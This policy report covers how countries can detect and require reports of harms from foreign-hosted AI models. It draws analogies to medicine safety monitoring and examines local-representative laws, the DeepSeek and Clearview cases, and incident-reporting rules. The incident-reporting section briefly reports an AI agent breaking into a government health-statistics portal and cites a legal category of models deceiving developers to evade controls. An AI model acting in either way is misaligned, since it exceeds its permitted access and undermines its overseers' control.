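# Detecting and reporting harms from AI models built and hosted abroad

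## The problem, and what medicine regulation has to do with it

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot usually runs on servers that its developer owns or rents, and people in other countries use it over the internet. A few countries build nearly all the capable models. Elsewhere, hospitals, banks and ministries rely on models from foreign companies, many of which have no local office. If one of these models causes harm, the local authorities may not know which model it was and may have no power over the company that runs it. Countries that import most of their medicines have faced a similar difficulty for decades and have built institutions to deal with it.

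In this invented example, a nurse in a small-town clinic is filling in a treatment card for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis who is about to start methotrexate, which people with this disease take once a week. The clinic pays for a chatbot app from a company in the capital, and the nurse asks it for the usual dose. The app sends the question to a language model on servers in another country and displays its answer of 10 milligrams once a day. The nurse copies this onto the card. Daily methotrexate can shut down the bone marrow, and eleven days later the patient is in the district hospital with mouth sores, a fever and almost no white blood cells.

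Quite possibly, nobody notices what happened. The hospital doctor sees a serious infection in a patient on a drug that weakens the immune system, and learns about the daily dosing only by asking or reading the card. Even then, the obvious explanation is that the nurse made a mistake, and the nurse may have forgotten the app or prefer not to mention it.

Even if the nurse does mention it, the clinic cannot tell which model gave the answer, because the screen shows only the app's name. The company in the capital knows which developer it pays, but it may have changed models last month or may send short questions to a cheaper model. Unless it logged each answer, it can only guess at the version. The developer probably has the best records but has never heard of the clinic.

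It is unclear whom the clinic should tell. The medicines regulator takes reports about methotrexate, but there was nothing wrong with the tablets. The ministry for digital affairs may have an AI strategy but no one to read complaints. The company in the capital has a support address and can switch off its own app, but that would not fix other apps in the country that use the same model. Only the developer can correct the model, and it has neither an office in the country nor a local representative (a person or firm that a foreign company appoints to answer to the authorities).

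### The parties, and how a foreign model arrives

The *developer* is the company that trains a model and controls its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model answers. A *provider* puts a model or system on the market under its own name. The provider is often the developer, but here the app's provider is the company in the capital. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, in this case the clinic. An *importing country* is one where people use a model built and hosted in another country.

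A foreign model can reach a country by three routes. The simplest is direct use, as when a pharmacist opens a foreign company's chatbot on a phone. No local firm is involved, so the user is the only person in the country whom the authorities can question.

The clinic's app is an example of another route, in which a local product calls a foreign model through a programming interface and its developer pays for each request. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that foundation models need a lot of data and computing power to produce but can support many different applications. A small software company can therefore pay to use a model it could not afford to train. The local company gives the authorities someone to contact, but it also makes the cause of a harm harder to find, because it adds its own instructions to the model and sometimes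 trains it further. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) warns that firms adapting a general-purpose model can introduce new risks by accident or weaken its safety features. The methotrexate answer might come from the original model or from a change made by the company in the capital.

A hospital or university can also download a model and run it on its own machines, if the developer has published the weights. This is a borderline case of the problem. The developer cannot see how the hospital uses its copy and cannot take it back, but the hospital knows which file it is running, can keep it for testing, and is subject to the local courts. A foreign model is hard to trace and to stop when its users depend on a machine abroad, as they do when they use the model directly or through a local product that calls it. A hosting company in a third country may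 also run published weights and sell access to them. A clinic that buys this access again depends on a foreign server, but the host, rather than the developer, can switch the model off.

### How common the position is

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rules, is the best recent evidence on countries without a leading AI developer. It starts from the observation that companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. It then examines nineteen countries, from Peru, Kenya and Nigeria to Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, plus the European Union. The survey counts a jurisdiction as having no "frontier" developer if no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations by 30 July 2026, a threshold taken from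 a Californian statute. France and Canada were borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but published estimates put both below the threshold.

Five researchers searched for and coded four kinds of provision between 8 June and 30 July 2026: duties to assess large-scale risk; testing and verification; prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches; and the reporting of serious incidents. They worked from official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, and did not accept summaries or news reports as sources. If they completed a search and found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

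The search found 101 instruments (statutes, guidance, strategies and bills). Only 22 percent of their provisions are in binding law. South Africa, which withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, had no provision that met the team's test. Half the jurisdictions sampled impose no duty of their own to report serious incidents.

The 22 percent figure describes what rule-makers have written. It is a poor measure of how strong the rules are, because the coders normally made one record for each section of a text. The team learned about practice only through a few interviews. In one, a Japanese expert said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so guidance may have more force than its wording suggests. That is plausible for a firm in Tokyo that will need the ministry's goodwill later, but it is less clear why a developer with no office in the country would read guidance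 the same way.

Binding rules can miss the developer too. Schwab and colleagues found 52 legal or official definitions of general-purpose AI or some part of it. Half describe a model, only four describe a system in the sense of the EU's AI Act, and most of the others don't specify which they mean. This matters because an obligation on the model falls on the developer abroad, whereas an obligation on the system built around it can fall on the company in the capital or on the clinic.

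The sample is also not representative, as the mapping acknowledges. Jurisdictions were chosen for their markets, regional influence or regulatory activity, and partly for the languages the researchers could read. Most small and poor countries are left out. They are unlikely to have more binding law on AI than Japan or Canada, but the mapping cannot confirm that. The test also covers only where companies have their headquarters, not where their servers are. Some of the twenty jurisdictions may well host foreign models in domestic data centres, which would give their authorities a little more to work with than the clinic's country has.

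### How medicine regulators learn of harm

Some harms from medicines, like some harms from AI models, appear only in use. A drug goes through clinical trials before approval, but these involve relatively few, selected people for a short time, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*. Some side effects emerge only later, when people with other illnesses take the drug or when people take it for years. Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing and preventing such harms once a medicine is on the market.

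Medicine safety monitoring begins with reports of suspected harm. A nurse who sees liver damage in a patient on a new tablet can report it to the national pharmacovigilance centre without showing that the tablet was the cause. National centres share their reports in a common database, VigiBase, through a WHO programme that dates from 1968. According to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database in the journal *Drug Safety*, it held over 40 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024. About four-fifths concern medicines and the rest vaccines.

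The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which keeps the database for WHO, regularly screens it for *signals*. A signal is information, typically from more than one report, that a medicine may be causing a new harm or that a known harm differs from what doctors had believed. The centre's *What is a signal?* stresses that a signal is only a hypothesis. It justifies a causality assessment, in which experts judge whether the link between drug and harm is credible.

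If they think it is, the centre sends the signal to the national authorities, and also to the manufacturer when a single company is responsible for the drug. The centre's role ends there. National regulators decide what to do, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Communicating signals*, and may issue a public warning, give patients new information or take the drug off the market. Countries therefore work together to detect harm, but each one decides how to respond. This suits a small country well, because three odd cases of liver damage mean little on their own but can mean a good deal next to two hundred similar cases from elsewhere.

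Several researchers want to apply this to AI. Gailmard and colleagues argue that many risks of general-purpose models depend on context and appear only after release, and that companies know far more about these risks than regulators do. They think reports of harm would narrow that gap. They say lawmakers would have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file it and by when, who can see it, and what penalties and protections apply. They would at first require reports only for a narrow class of severe events, because they fear a broad duty would make the useful reports hard to find. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend adverse-event reporting, because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm.

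Both proposals are designed for American authorities. Gailmard and colleagues can point to US agencies that can already recall unsafe products, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote for California, where many of the leading developers are based. Neither group has to explain how a report leads to action when the developer is beyond the authorities' reach, which is the problem the clinic's country faces.

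### A health system that imports its medicines

Poorer countries' experience with medicines is more useful here than the American proposals. Countries in WHO's African Region import between 70 and 100 percent of their finished medicines and 99 percent of their vaccines, according to WHO's *Framework for strengthening local production of medicines, vaccines, and other health technologies* (2024), which takes the figures from a 2022 report. The article *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa* puts the share of imported medicines for the continent at 95 percent, which is consistent with that range.

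In such a system the factory is usually abroad, and the regulator has few means of checking what it sends. According to WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025), seven of the region's 47 national medicines authorities had reached the level at which WHO considers a regulator stable and well-functioning, while 37 were at the lowest level. Only 25 countries regularly checked all kinds of medical products on their markets. The region had ten WHO-approved quality-control laboratories, three of them in South Africa and none in Central Africa.

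A small market also weakens a regulator. Namibia has only one manufacturer of medicines, which cannot meet national demand. *Factors contributing to human and veterinary medicine shortages in developing countries* reports that the country's orders are often too small for foreign suppliers, and that some of them withdraw their products. A regulator that depends on such suppliers has to be cautious about making demands. The same may be true for a country whose users bring a foreign AI developer very little revenue.

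These countries rely partly on work done elsewhere. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) describes prequalification, a service in which WHO assesses medicines for countries that do not yet have a strong regulator. The shared database also lets these countries use reports from others. But WHO's *The global smart pharmacovigilance strategy* describes safety monitoring as too often fragmented and underfunded, especially in low- and middle-income countries, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution urging governments to strengthen it. Medicine is therefore a useful comparison for both its methods and its failures.

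The comparison also has limits, and two differences matter throughout this report. The first is that a medicine comes as a fixed physical batch. The box carries a batch number, and a regulator with doubts can send the remaining tablets to a laboratory, abroad if need be. WHO did this in 2019 and 2020, and reports that laboratories fully tested 437 samples of antibiotics and malaria drugs from the African Region and found quality problems in 190. A hosted model leaves no such sample. The developer can replace it overnight, or change the instructions and filters around it, and keep the same name. If the nurse asks about methotrexate again the next morning and gets the right answer, that proves little, because the model may have changed and because language models can answer the same question differently from one try to the next.

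The other difference is that a medicine, unlike a hosted model, crosses a border. A shipment of tablets comes through a port or an airport, where customs officers can hold it, and an importer has signed for it. These checks are far from perfect, and *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa* describes authorities struggling to keep track of goods from numerous manufacturers through many points of entry. Still, somebody inside the country has handled the goods and can answer questions about them. With a hosted model, only the question and the answer travel, and there may be no importer. But a hosted model is easier to fix. Health workers have to track down a bad batch of tablets clinic by clinic, whereas a developer who learns of the methotrexate error and accepts that the model is at fault can correct it for every clinic at once.

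## Legal presence, and what a local representative can do

No official in the clinic's country can make the developer correct the methotrexate error, or even reply to a letter. One remedy is to require foreign developers to have a representative in the country who must answer to the authorities. The EU, Vietnam and South Korea have each included a version of this requirement in their AI laws. These duties are new, and most of the evidence on whether they can work comes from older laws on personal data and medicines.

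### What counts as presence

A company has *legal presence* in a country if it has an office, subsidiary or appointed agent there on which the authorities can serve orders. Serving an order means delivering it in a way the law recognises, so that deadlines start and the company cannot later say it never received the order. People often call a foreign company "covered" by a country's law when it has no legal presence there.

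Many laws are written to apply to conduct abroad. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users, according to *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* ("What is the role of a domestic agent?") by the lawyer 이 (2026). A clause like this determines whether a company is breaking the law, but it does not ensure that the company has anyone in Seoul who can receive an official letter.

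A *contact point* is an address that the company promises to monitor. It may be only a mailbox read in another country by someone with no authority to bind the company. A *representative with a mandate* is a person or firm inside the country that the company has authorised in writing to deal with the authorities. An *establishment with assets* is an office or subsidiary with staff and assets that a court can seize, such as a bank account and perhaps property. Only the representative and the establishment count as legal presence.

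| | Write to the company | Serve an order | Obtain documents | Collect a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law that applies abroad | Yes, at its foreign address | Only with help from the other state or the company | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company pays or a foreign court helps |
| Contact point | Yes, locally | Only if the law treats delivery there as service | Only if the company agrees | No |
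| Representative with a mandate | Yes | Yes | Those the representative must keep or can get | From the representative, only if the law makes it liable |
| Establishment with assets | Yes | Yes | Yes, but files at the parent company may be harder to get | Yes, up to the value of the local assets |

An establishment gives an authority the most power, but its staff may know little about the model, since a developer's local subsidiary might only sell subscriptions. In *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* ("Only Anthropic has registered a domestic agent"), an official at South Korea's science ministry told the reporter 이 (2026) that the need for a representative depends on who actually runs the service. If the head office abroad runs it, the ministry sees a need for a representative even when the company already has a Korean subsidiary.

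### The EU, Vietnam and South Korea

The EU's AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before putting a high-risk system (Article 22) or a general-purpose model (Article 54) on the EU market. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants.

The representative of a model provider checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. It must also answer reasoned requests for information from the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, and cooperate in any action the authorities take over the model. The authorities can address the representative instead of the provider. The Article 22 representative has similar tasks, and must also give authorities access to a system's automatic logs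 as far as the provider controls them. In a case like the clinic's, those logs could be more useful than the rest of the file. Neither list of tasks includes reporting incidents, which the Act leaves to the provider.

A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the authorities why. This gives a professional representative a reason to check what its client is doing. The authorities may get an early warning, but they also lose their local contact when they most need one.

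Article 54 exempts providers of open-source models from appointing a representative if they release the model under a free licence and publish the weights and certain information about the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The exemption makes sense for a hospital that runs its own copy, but less sense for a clinic that uses the same model through a server abroad, because the clinic cannot tell from the published weights what that server was running on a given day.

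Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. According to the English text in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the government's news portal, Article 14(6) requires a foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a legal contact point in the country. The provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there only if an outside body must certify the system before use. The Prime Minister decides which systems need this certification. Providers classify their own systems, so a foreign company initially judges for itself whether it needs a contact point, although the authorities can later require it to classify the system again.

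The clinic's app shows a gap in this design. Under the Vietnamese definition, too, the app's provider is the company in the capital, so the provider is already in the country. Article 14(6) does not mention foreign developers, so the company that trained the model behind the app would apparently not need anyone in Vietnam. Article 54 of the EU's Act covers this case better because it applies to the model.

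Article 36 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires AI companies with no address or business office in the country to appoint a domestic agent if they meet any one of four thresholds set by decree. A company meets one if its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, or at least 10 billion won from AI services, if it averaged at least 1 million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year, or if it has already been fined under a particular provision of the act. The user threshold would be of little use to a small importing country, because a chatbot could be in every clinic in a country of five million people and still have far fewer than a million users a day.

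The lawyer 이 lists three tasks for the Korean agent. It submits the results of the safety measures that operators of the most advanced AI must take. It asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact". It also supports the safety measures that the act requires for high-impact systems, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. The list does not include incident reporting. If the agent breaks the law while doing this work, the breach counts as the company's own under the act.

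A company that fails to appoint an agent faces a fine of 20 million won, about 15,000 dollars. For a company that just meets the 1 trillion won threshold, that is 0.002 percent of a year's revenue. The fine is the same for a first offence and a third, so companies can't expect a lighter fine the first time, as the lawyer 이 warns, but they also don't face a larger one for repeat offences. By comparison, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

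### Who has complied in Korea

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Korean act took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had appointed an agent and completed its registration. Google had filed papers and was correcting them, and OpenAI had not finished the process, according to the reporter 이. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to hear why they were late and press them to register.

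The size and timing of the fine may be part of the explanation, since the government had promised not to impose fines under the act for at least a year. People in the industry gave the reporter two other reasons. The large companies had been talking to the ministry since before the law began and saw no urgency in a formal appointment. Some may also have been waiting for the rules to settle, because a bill from May 2026 would make companies choose their Korean subsidiary first, name a responsible employee and keep a permanent line of contact. This suggests that the ministry could reach OpenAI even without a registered agent. A company that hopes to sell a great deal in a rich market responds to officials there anyway. Consumers, smaller agencies and ministries in countries that matter little to the company have no such line of contact.

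*Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korea's consumer and competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, issued guidelines on 18 November 2026 for appointing a local representative under the e-commerce law. The duty begins on 21 January 2027. The guidelines cover foreign online businesses with global sales of at least 1 trillion won or an average of at least 1 million Korean users a month, a far lower threshold than 1 million a day. They also cover any company that has broken the e-commerce law, has harmed consumers or seems likely to, and has been ordered to hand over information. The commission discussed the guidelines with Alibaba, Temu and OpenAI in October. It will allow a three-month adjustment period, but the deadline for appointing a representative stays the same.

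The e-commerce representative will receive legal notices and deal with both investigators and consumers, so its role is broader than that of the agent under the AI act. A foreign chatbot company may soon need representatives under Korea's privacy, AI and e-commerce laws, each answering to a different authority. One firm could presumably do all three jobs, but a user with a complaint would still have to work out which authority to approach.

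### DeepSeek in Italy

The fullest record of an authority confronting an AI company with no local presence comes from Italy. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose chatbot spread around the world within days in January 2025. The lawyer D'Ottavio recounts in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* that the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained about DeepSeek to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. The case fell under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 27 of the GDPR requires most companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it to appoint a representative there in writing.

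On 28 January the Garante wrote to Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek, the two companies behind the service. In its public notice, *IA*, it cited a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. It asked the companies what personal data they collected and from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. According to Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, it also asked what information they had used to train the system and, if they had collected data from websites, how they had informed the people concerned. The companies had 20 days to answer.

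The companies answered the next day. According to the order that followed, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their handling of personal data. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores. The website still worked, though with limits on new registrations, and people with existing accounts could keep using it. The Garante concluded that the companies were plainly offering the service to people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied.

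The Garante issued its order the same day and addressed it to an office building in the Haidian district of Beijing. It found that the companies had failed to cooperate, that their privacy policy existed only in English and did not give the legal basis for each use of data, and that they stored data in China in breach of the GDPR's security rules. It also found that they had violated Article 27 by not appointing a representative. The Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, and threatened them with fines and a criminal penalty if they ignored the order.

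A year later, the ban was still in force and the investigation had produced no settlement (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). DeepSeek revised its privacy policy in February 2025, adding a section for European users, but it still had no representative in the EU. Greece's data protection authority, the Hellenic DPA, opened its own investigation that month and on 21 May ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative. A week later the company reported that it had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the Greek authority closed the case the next day (Digital Policy Alert, *Greece*). Christakis and Raj conclude that authorities may get faster results from clear-cut demands than from broad investigations. They may be right, but appointing a representative was also among the least burdensome things anyone had asked of DeepSeek.

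Appointing a representative did not make DeepSeek more compliant. On 6 May 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner had asked it to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China or bring the transfers into line with EU law. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June, a month after it appointed a representative, the commissioner had to turn to Apple and Google instead (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025). The commissioner could act alone because DeepSeek had no European branch, which would have come under the authority where the branch was located (The Star, *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek*, 2025). The lack of a branch was therefore a disadvantage for DeepSeek too, since it had to deal with a dozen authorities at once.

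DeepSeek's dealings with another Italian authority went better. On 2 April 2025 the competition and consumer regulator, AGCM, opened a case about whether DeepSeek warned its users clearly enough that the chatbot can invent facts. AGCM's decision (2025) describes DeepSeek as having no offices outside China. The first step it records DeepSeek taking was a request to see the file on 27 August, ten weeks after AGCM published notice of the case in its bulletin. In September DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered to display a permanent warning in Italian, translate its terms of use and work on reducing false answers. AGCM judged this sufficient, and noted that translating the terms would be the first time DeepSeek had adapted its site for a particular country.

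The same company had told the Garante in January that it did not operate in Italy, but it told AGCM that people in Italy had been able to open its chat page since November 2023. On 10 December 2025, AGCM typed an Italian greeting into DeepSeek for its case file and got a reply, which suggests that people in Italy could still use the service more than ten months after the Garante had ordered the companies to stop processing their data.

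South Korea had the quickest success. Its privacy regulator had to contact DeepSeek by email because the company had no representative there either. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek admitted neglecting Korean law, suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 and named a local representative by the end of the month. It then let users refuse to have their questions used for training, published a privacy policy in Korean and stopped sending users' questions to another Chinese company. Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped.

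Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the contrast with Europe. The Korean regulator had a reputation for severity and had once ordered a company to destroy an AI model. Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek as a market than any single European country. And Korea was tightening its law to make foreign companies name their own local subsidiary as representative, whereas the GDPR accepts an outside firm. The first two explanations are plausible. The third is weak, because DeepSeek had no Korean subsidiary to name, and the stricter rule took effect only in October 2025, after the company had complied. The Korean regulator may also have encouraged compliance by identifying specific defects and letting the service return once DeepSeek had dealt with them.

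### The local agent in medicine

Medicine regulators have long made local presence a condition of sale. In the EU, only a company established there can hold a marketing authorisation, the licence to sell a medicine. The holder must also have a *qualified person for pharmacovigilance* at its disposal at all times. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for the company's system for collecting and assessing reports of harm. A regulator can ask at any time for the file that describes the system, and the company must send a copy within seven days.

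Importing countries with smaller budgets have simpler rules on local representatives. Nigeria's medicines agency, for example, expects a foreign manufacturer to give a local representative power of attorney before it will register a product. The representative may also be the importer, in which case it has money tied up in the tablets in its warehouse and a strong interest in keeping the regulator satisfied.

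The qualified person runs the system that collects reports, whereas an authorised representative under Article 54 keeps documents and answers questions about them. A regulator who calls the qualified person about three cases of liver damage should therefore reach somebody who already knows about them or can find out the same day. A comparable person at an AI developer would need access to users' complaints, the logs and the list of model versions. None of the three AI laws requires such access in its rules on representatives.

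Medicines regulators also have more leverage, because a manufacturer needs permission before it can sell anything and can lose that permission by dismissing its agent. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a representative to be appointed before a model goes on the market, but nobody can check this at the border when the model is hosted. DeepSeek, for example, already had users in Italy when the Garante sent its first letter.

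### Whether a representative would produce reports

The argument for requiring a representative is that authorities cannot compel an absent company, that they can compel a representative, and that compulsion will bring in reports of harm. Clearview AI is the best evidence for the first premise. This American company built a face-recognition service from billions of photographs copied from the internet, and it had no office in the EU. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros. The French authority added 5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was obeying the authority's order, and the Dutch authority imposed 30.5 million in 2024. The penalties total 95.7 million euros. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

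So far Clearview seems to have been right about enforcement. The privacy group noyb complained in October 2025 that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against the company. American courts generally do not collect other countries' fines. Britain's regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022, but the dispute over whether British law even applied took years. One tribunal set the fine aside in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, and a higher one reversed that ruling in October 2025. Italy ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but such an order is no easier to enforce than a fine.

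Governments have two options when foreign companies don't pay penalties. They can pursue the people who run the company, who may be reachable when they travel. The Dutch regulator said it would examine whether Clearview's directors were personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A country could also require security in advance, such as a deposit in a local bank, as a condition of selling to hospitals or ministries, though this would work only for companies that want those customers.

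DeepSeek's case shows that the first premise is too strong. The company had no office in Korea or Italy, but it still did most of what the Korean regulator and AGCM wanted. DeepSeek probably acted differently from Clearview because it wanted users in those countries, whereas Clearview said it had no European customers. Regulators can influence a company with no local office if it values their market. This is unlikely to help the clinic's country much. Microsoft researchers put DeepSeek's share of the market at 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe, according to Christakis and Raj, but even a large number of people using a free chatbot brings in little money, and the regulators there cannot count on the attention that Seoul received.

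Whether the second premise holds depends on what one wants to compel. Under the GDPR, an authority can require the representative to supply information, and the representative must keep records of how the company processes data, as Romano explains. It is much harder to punish the representative for what the company does. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers a representative directly liable only for its own duties. The High Court in London reached a similar conclusion in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), in which a man sued the British representative of an American company over the company's handling of his data. Korea's AI act treats the agent's breach as the company's own, so the company cannot avoid liability by blaming its agent, but the authorities still have to collect the fine from abroad.

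This is why critics expect letterbox agents, meaning law firms or specialist companies that accept post for many clients, know nothing about their products and can promise nothing. Experience in Korea supports the critics. The reporter 이 notes that when the privacy regulator checked foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries, 16 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or a separate company as their agent. The regulator advised them to appoint the subsidiary instead, which the amended privacy law now requires.

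Naming the subsidiary works well where one exists, because the authority can then reach assets and staff as well as an address. For a company like DeepSeek, which has no offices outside China, the law has to make an outside agent more useful to the authority. It can require a named person who is always reachable, as the Korean bill would, and it can fine agents who neglect their own duties, as the EU's AI Act does for representatives of high-risk systems. Agents would then charge more and turn down doubtful clients. Those refusals would also be useful, because the authority learns something about a developer when no reputable firm will represent it.

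Small fines are a weaker objection to requiring a local representative than they seem. Korea's 20 million won fine will not worry OpenAI, but the GDPR's much larger maximum did not persuade DeepSeek to appoint a representative when it launched either. DeepSeek did so only after a specific order that named it and gave a date. The fines authorities impose can also be modest. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI 158,000 euros for several breaches, including appointing its EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The size of the fine probably matters less than whether the company needs a representative to get something it wants, such as the right to sell to public hospitals. Medicine works this way, and a government that buys AI for its own clinics could do the same without new power over foreign companies.

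Some companies may prefer to leave the country. DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian stores within a day of receiving the Garante's questions, before any order had been issued. A large developer can easily afford an agent, so a demand for one gives it little reason to leave Korea or the EU. The cost could be enough to make a developer leave a small market, particularly if the developer is small and faces the same demand from a hundred governments. A group of small countries could reduce that cost by accepting a common representative, just as one firm in Vienna represents DeepSeek under the GDPR for the whole EU. A company that leaves may also still be reachable by users, as in Italy, where DeepSeek's website stayed available. The country then still has the users and the harms but has lost its contact at the company.

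The premise that compulsion produces reports is the weakest of the three. A representative can pass on only what the developer tells it, and the EU's representatives hand over information in reply to a reasoned request, so the authority must already suspect something. In the methotrexate case, nobody does. Even with a local representative, the ministry would not know what to ask, and the representative would have no duty to report dosing errors that the developer had noticed elsewhere. DeepSeek's appointment of Prighter satisfied the Greek authority within a day, but DeepSeek only had to show that it had a representative. A representative will bring in reports of harm only if the law requires somebody to make them.

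## Who must report when the developer is abroad

Most of the duties to report AI harm that governments have written so far would not have helped the clinic. In their mapping of nineteen countries and the EU, Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a reporting duty in practice unless it has four elements: an *addressee*, the body that receives the report; a *trigger*, the event that activates the duty; a *deadline*; and a *consequence* for anyone who fails to report.

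If the clinic's country doesn't specify who receives reports, the company in the capital can write to any government mailbox and say that it has reported. If the country doesn't specify which harms must be reported, the company can decide for itself that the patient's infection was not serious enough. Without a deadline, the company can still be looking into the matter a year later, and without a penalty, it can keep quiet.

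In 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. No binding Australian rule on AI incidents specified where to report or by when. The government's inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method inadequate. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of first completing its own investigation. A company that can choose when to report will tend to wait until it has a full explanation, even though the harmed country would rather have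 an incomplete one sooner.

### Serious incidents, near misses and hazards

The trigger is the hardest element to write. A *serious incident* is an event involving an AI system that causes harm above a legal threshold. The methotrexate case qualifies because the patient was hospitalized with almost no white blood cells. If a pharmacist had read the card and refused to hand over the tablets, it would have been a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A *hazard* is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm. The model's tendency to recommend methotrexate daily would be a hazard if a tester found it before any nurse asked the model about the drug.

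*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that laws differ on whether an incident must cause harm to count. The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This excludes near misses. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, covers "critical safety incidents". Most kinds of these also require actual harm, but a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls counts even without harm if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

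Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count harm that one model causes in many places. If forty clinics each record a minor dosing error, the errors may count as forty events below the threshold or as one serious incident above it. The definitions do not settle this, and no rule in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires anyone to add up reports from different companies or models.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

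Incident reporting is the area where the mapping most often found no rule. Of its 105 records on the subject, 78 are confirmed absences and 27 are operative provisions, which impose or recommend some form of reporting. Eight jurisdictions have no duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own but are subject to the EU's. How much a government has written about AI is a poor guide to whether it addresses incident reporting. The Emirates have 32 provisions in the other areas studied and none on reporting, whereas three of Israel's eight provisions concern reporting.

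Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Two are in EU law, and the third is a resolution for Brazil's courts. The resolution requires public bodies to report adverse events involving generative AI to another part of the state within 72 hours or face corrective orders, but it does not apply to companies. Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a deadline in hours or days. Many of the others use words such as "promptly", so an authority cannot identify a date on which the duty has clearly been broken.

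Nine provisions address the provider of an AI model or system. Three EU laws are binding and in force. The other six provisions are EU guidance, a British evaluation template, Australian guidance, and two articles of a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years. Therefore, no non-EU jurisdiction in the sample, which excludes the United States and China, legally requires providers to report serious incidents.

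Some governments have added AI to their existing reporting systems for cyberattacks, financial crime or breaches of personal data. This has clear advantages, because the regulator already knows the firms and has powers over them, and staff know where to send reports. South Korea has binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but its only reporting duty is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. A draft notice for operators of high-performance AI, which was out for consultation in July 2026, may fill part of the gap.

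The disadvantage of an existing system is that it keeps its old trigger. An AI error that leaks no data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious transfer of money may not have to be reported, however much harm it does. The clinic has the same problem with its medicines regulator. But the trigger can be adapted. Israel's authority for money laundering and terrorist financing tells the bodies it oversees to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. A medicines regulator could similarly ask on its existing form whether anyone had used an AI system to choose the drug or the dose. This is probably the cheapest improvement available to a country with little money.

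### Vietnam's four reporters

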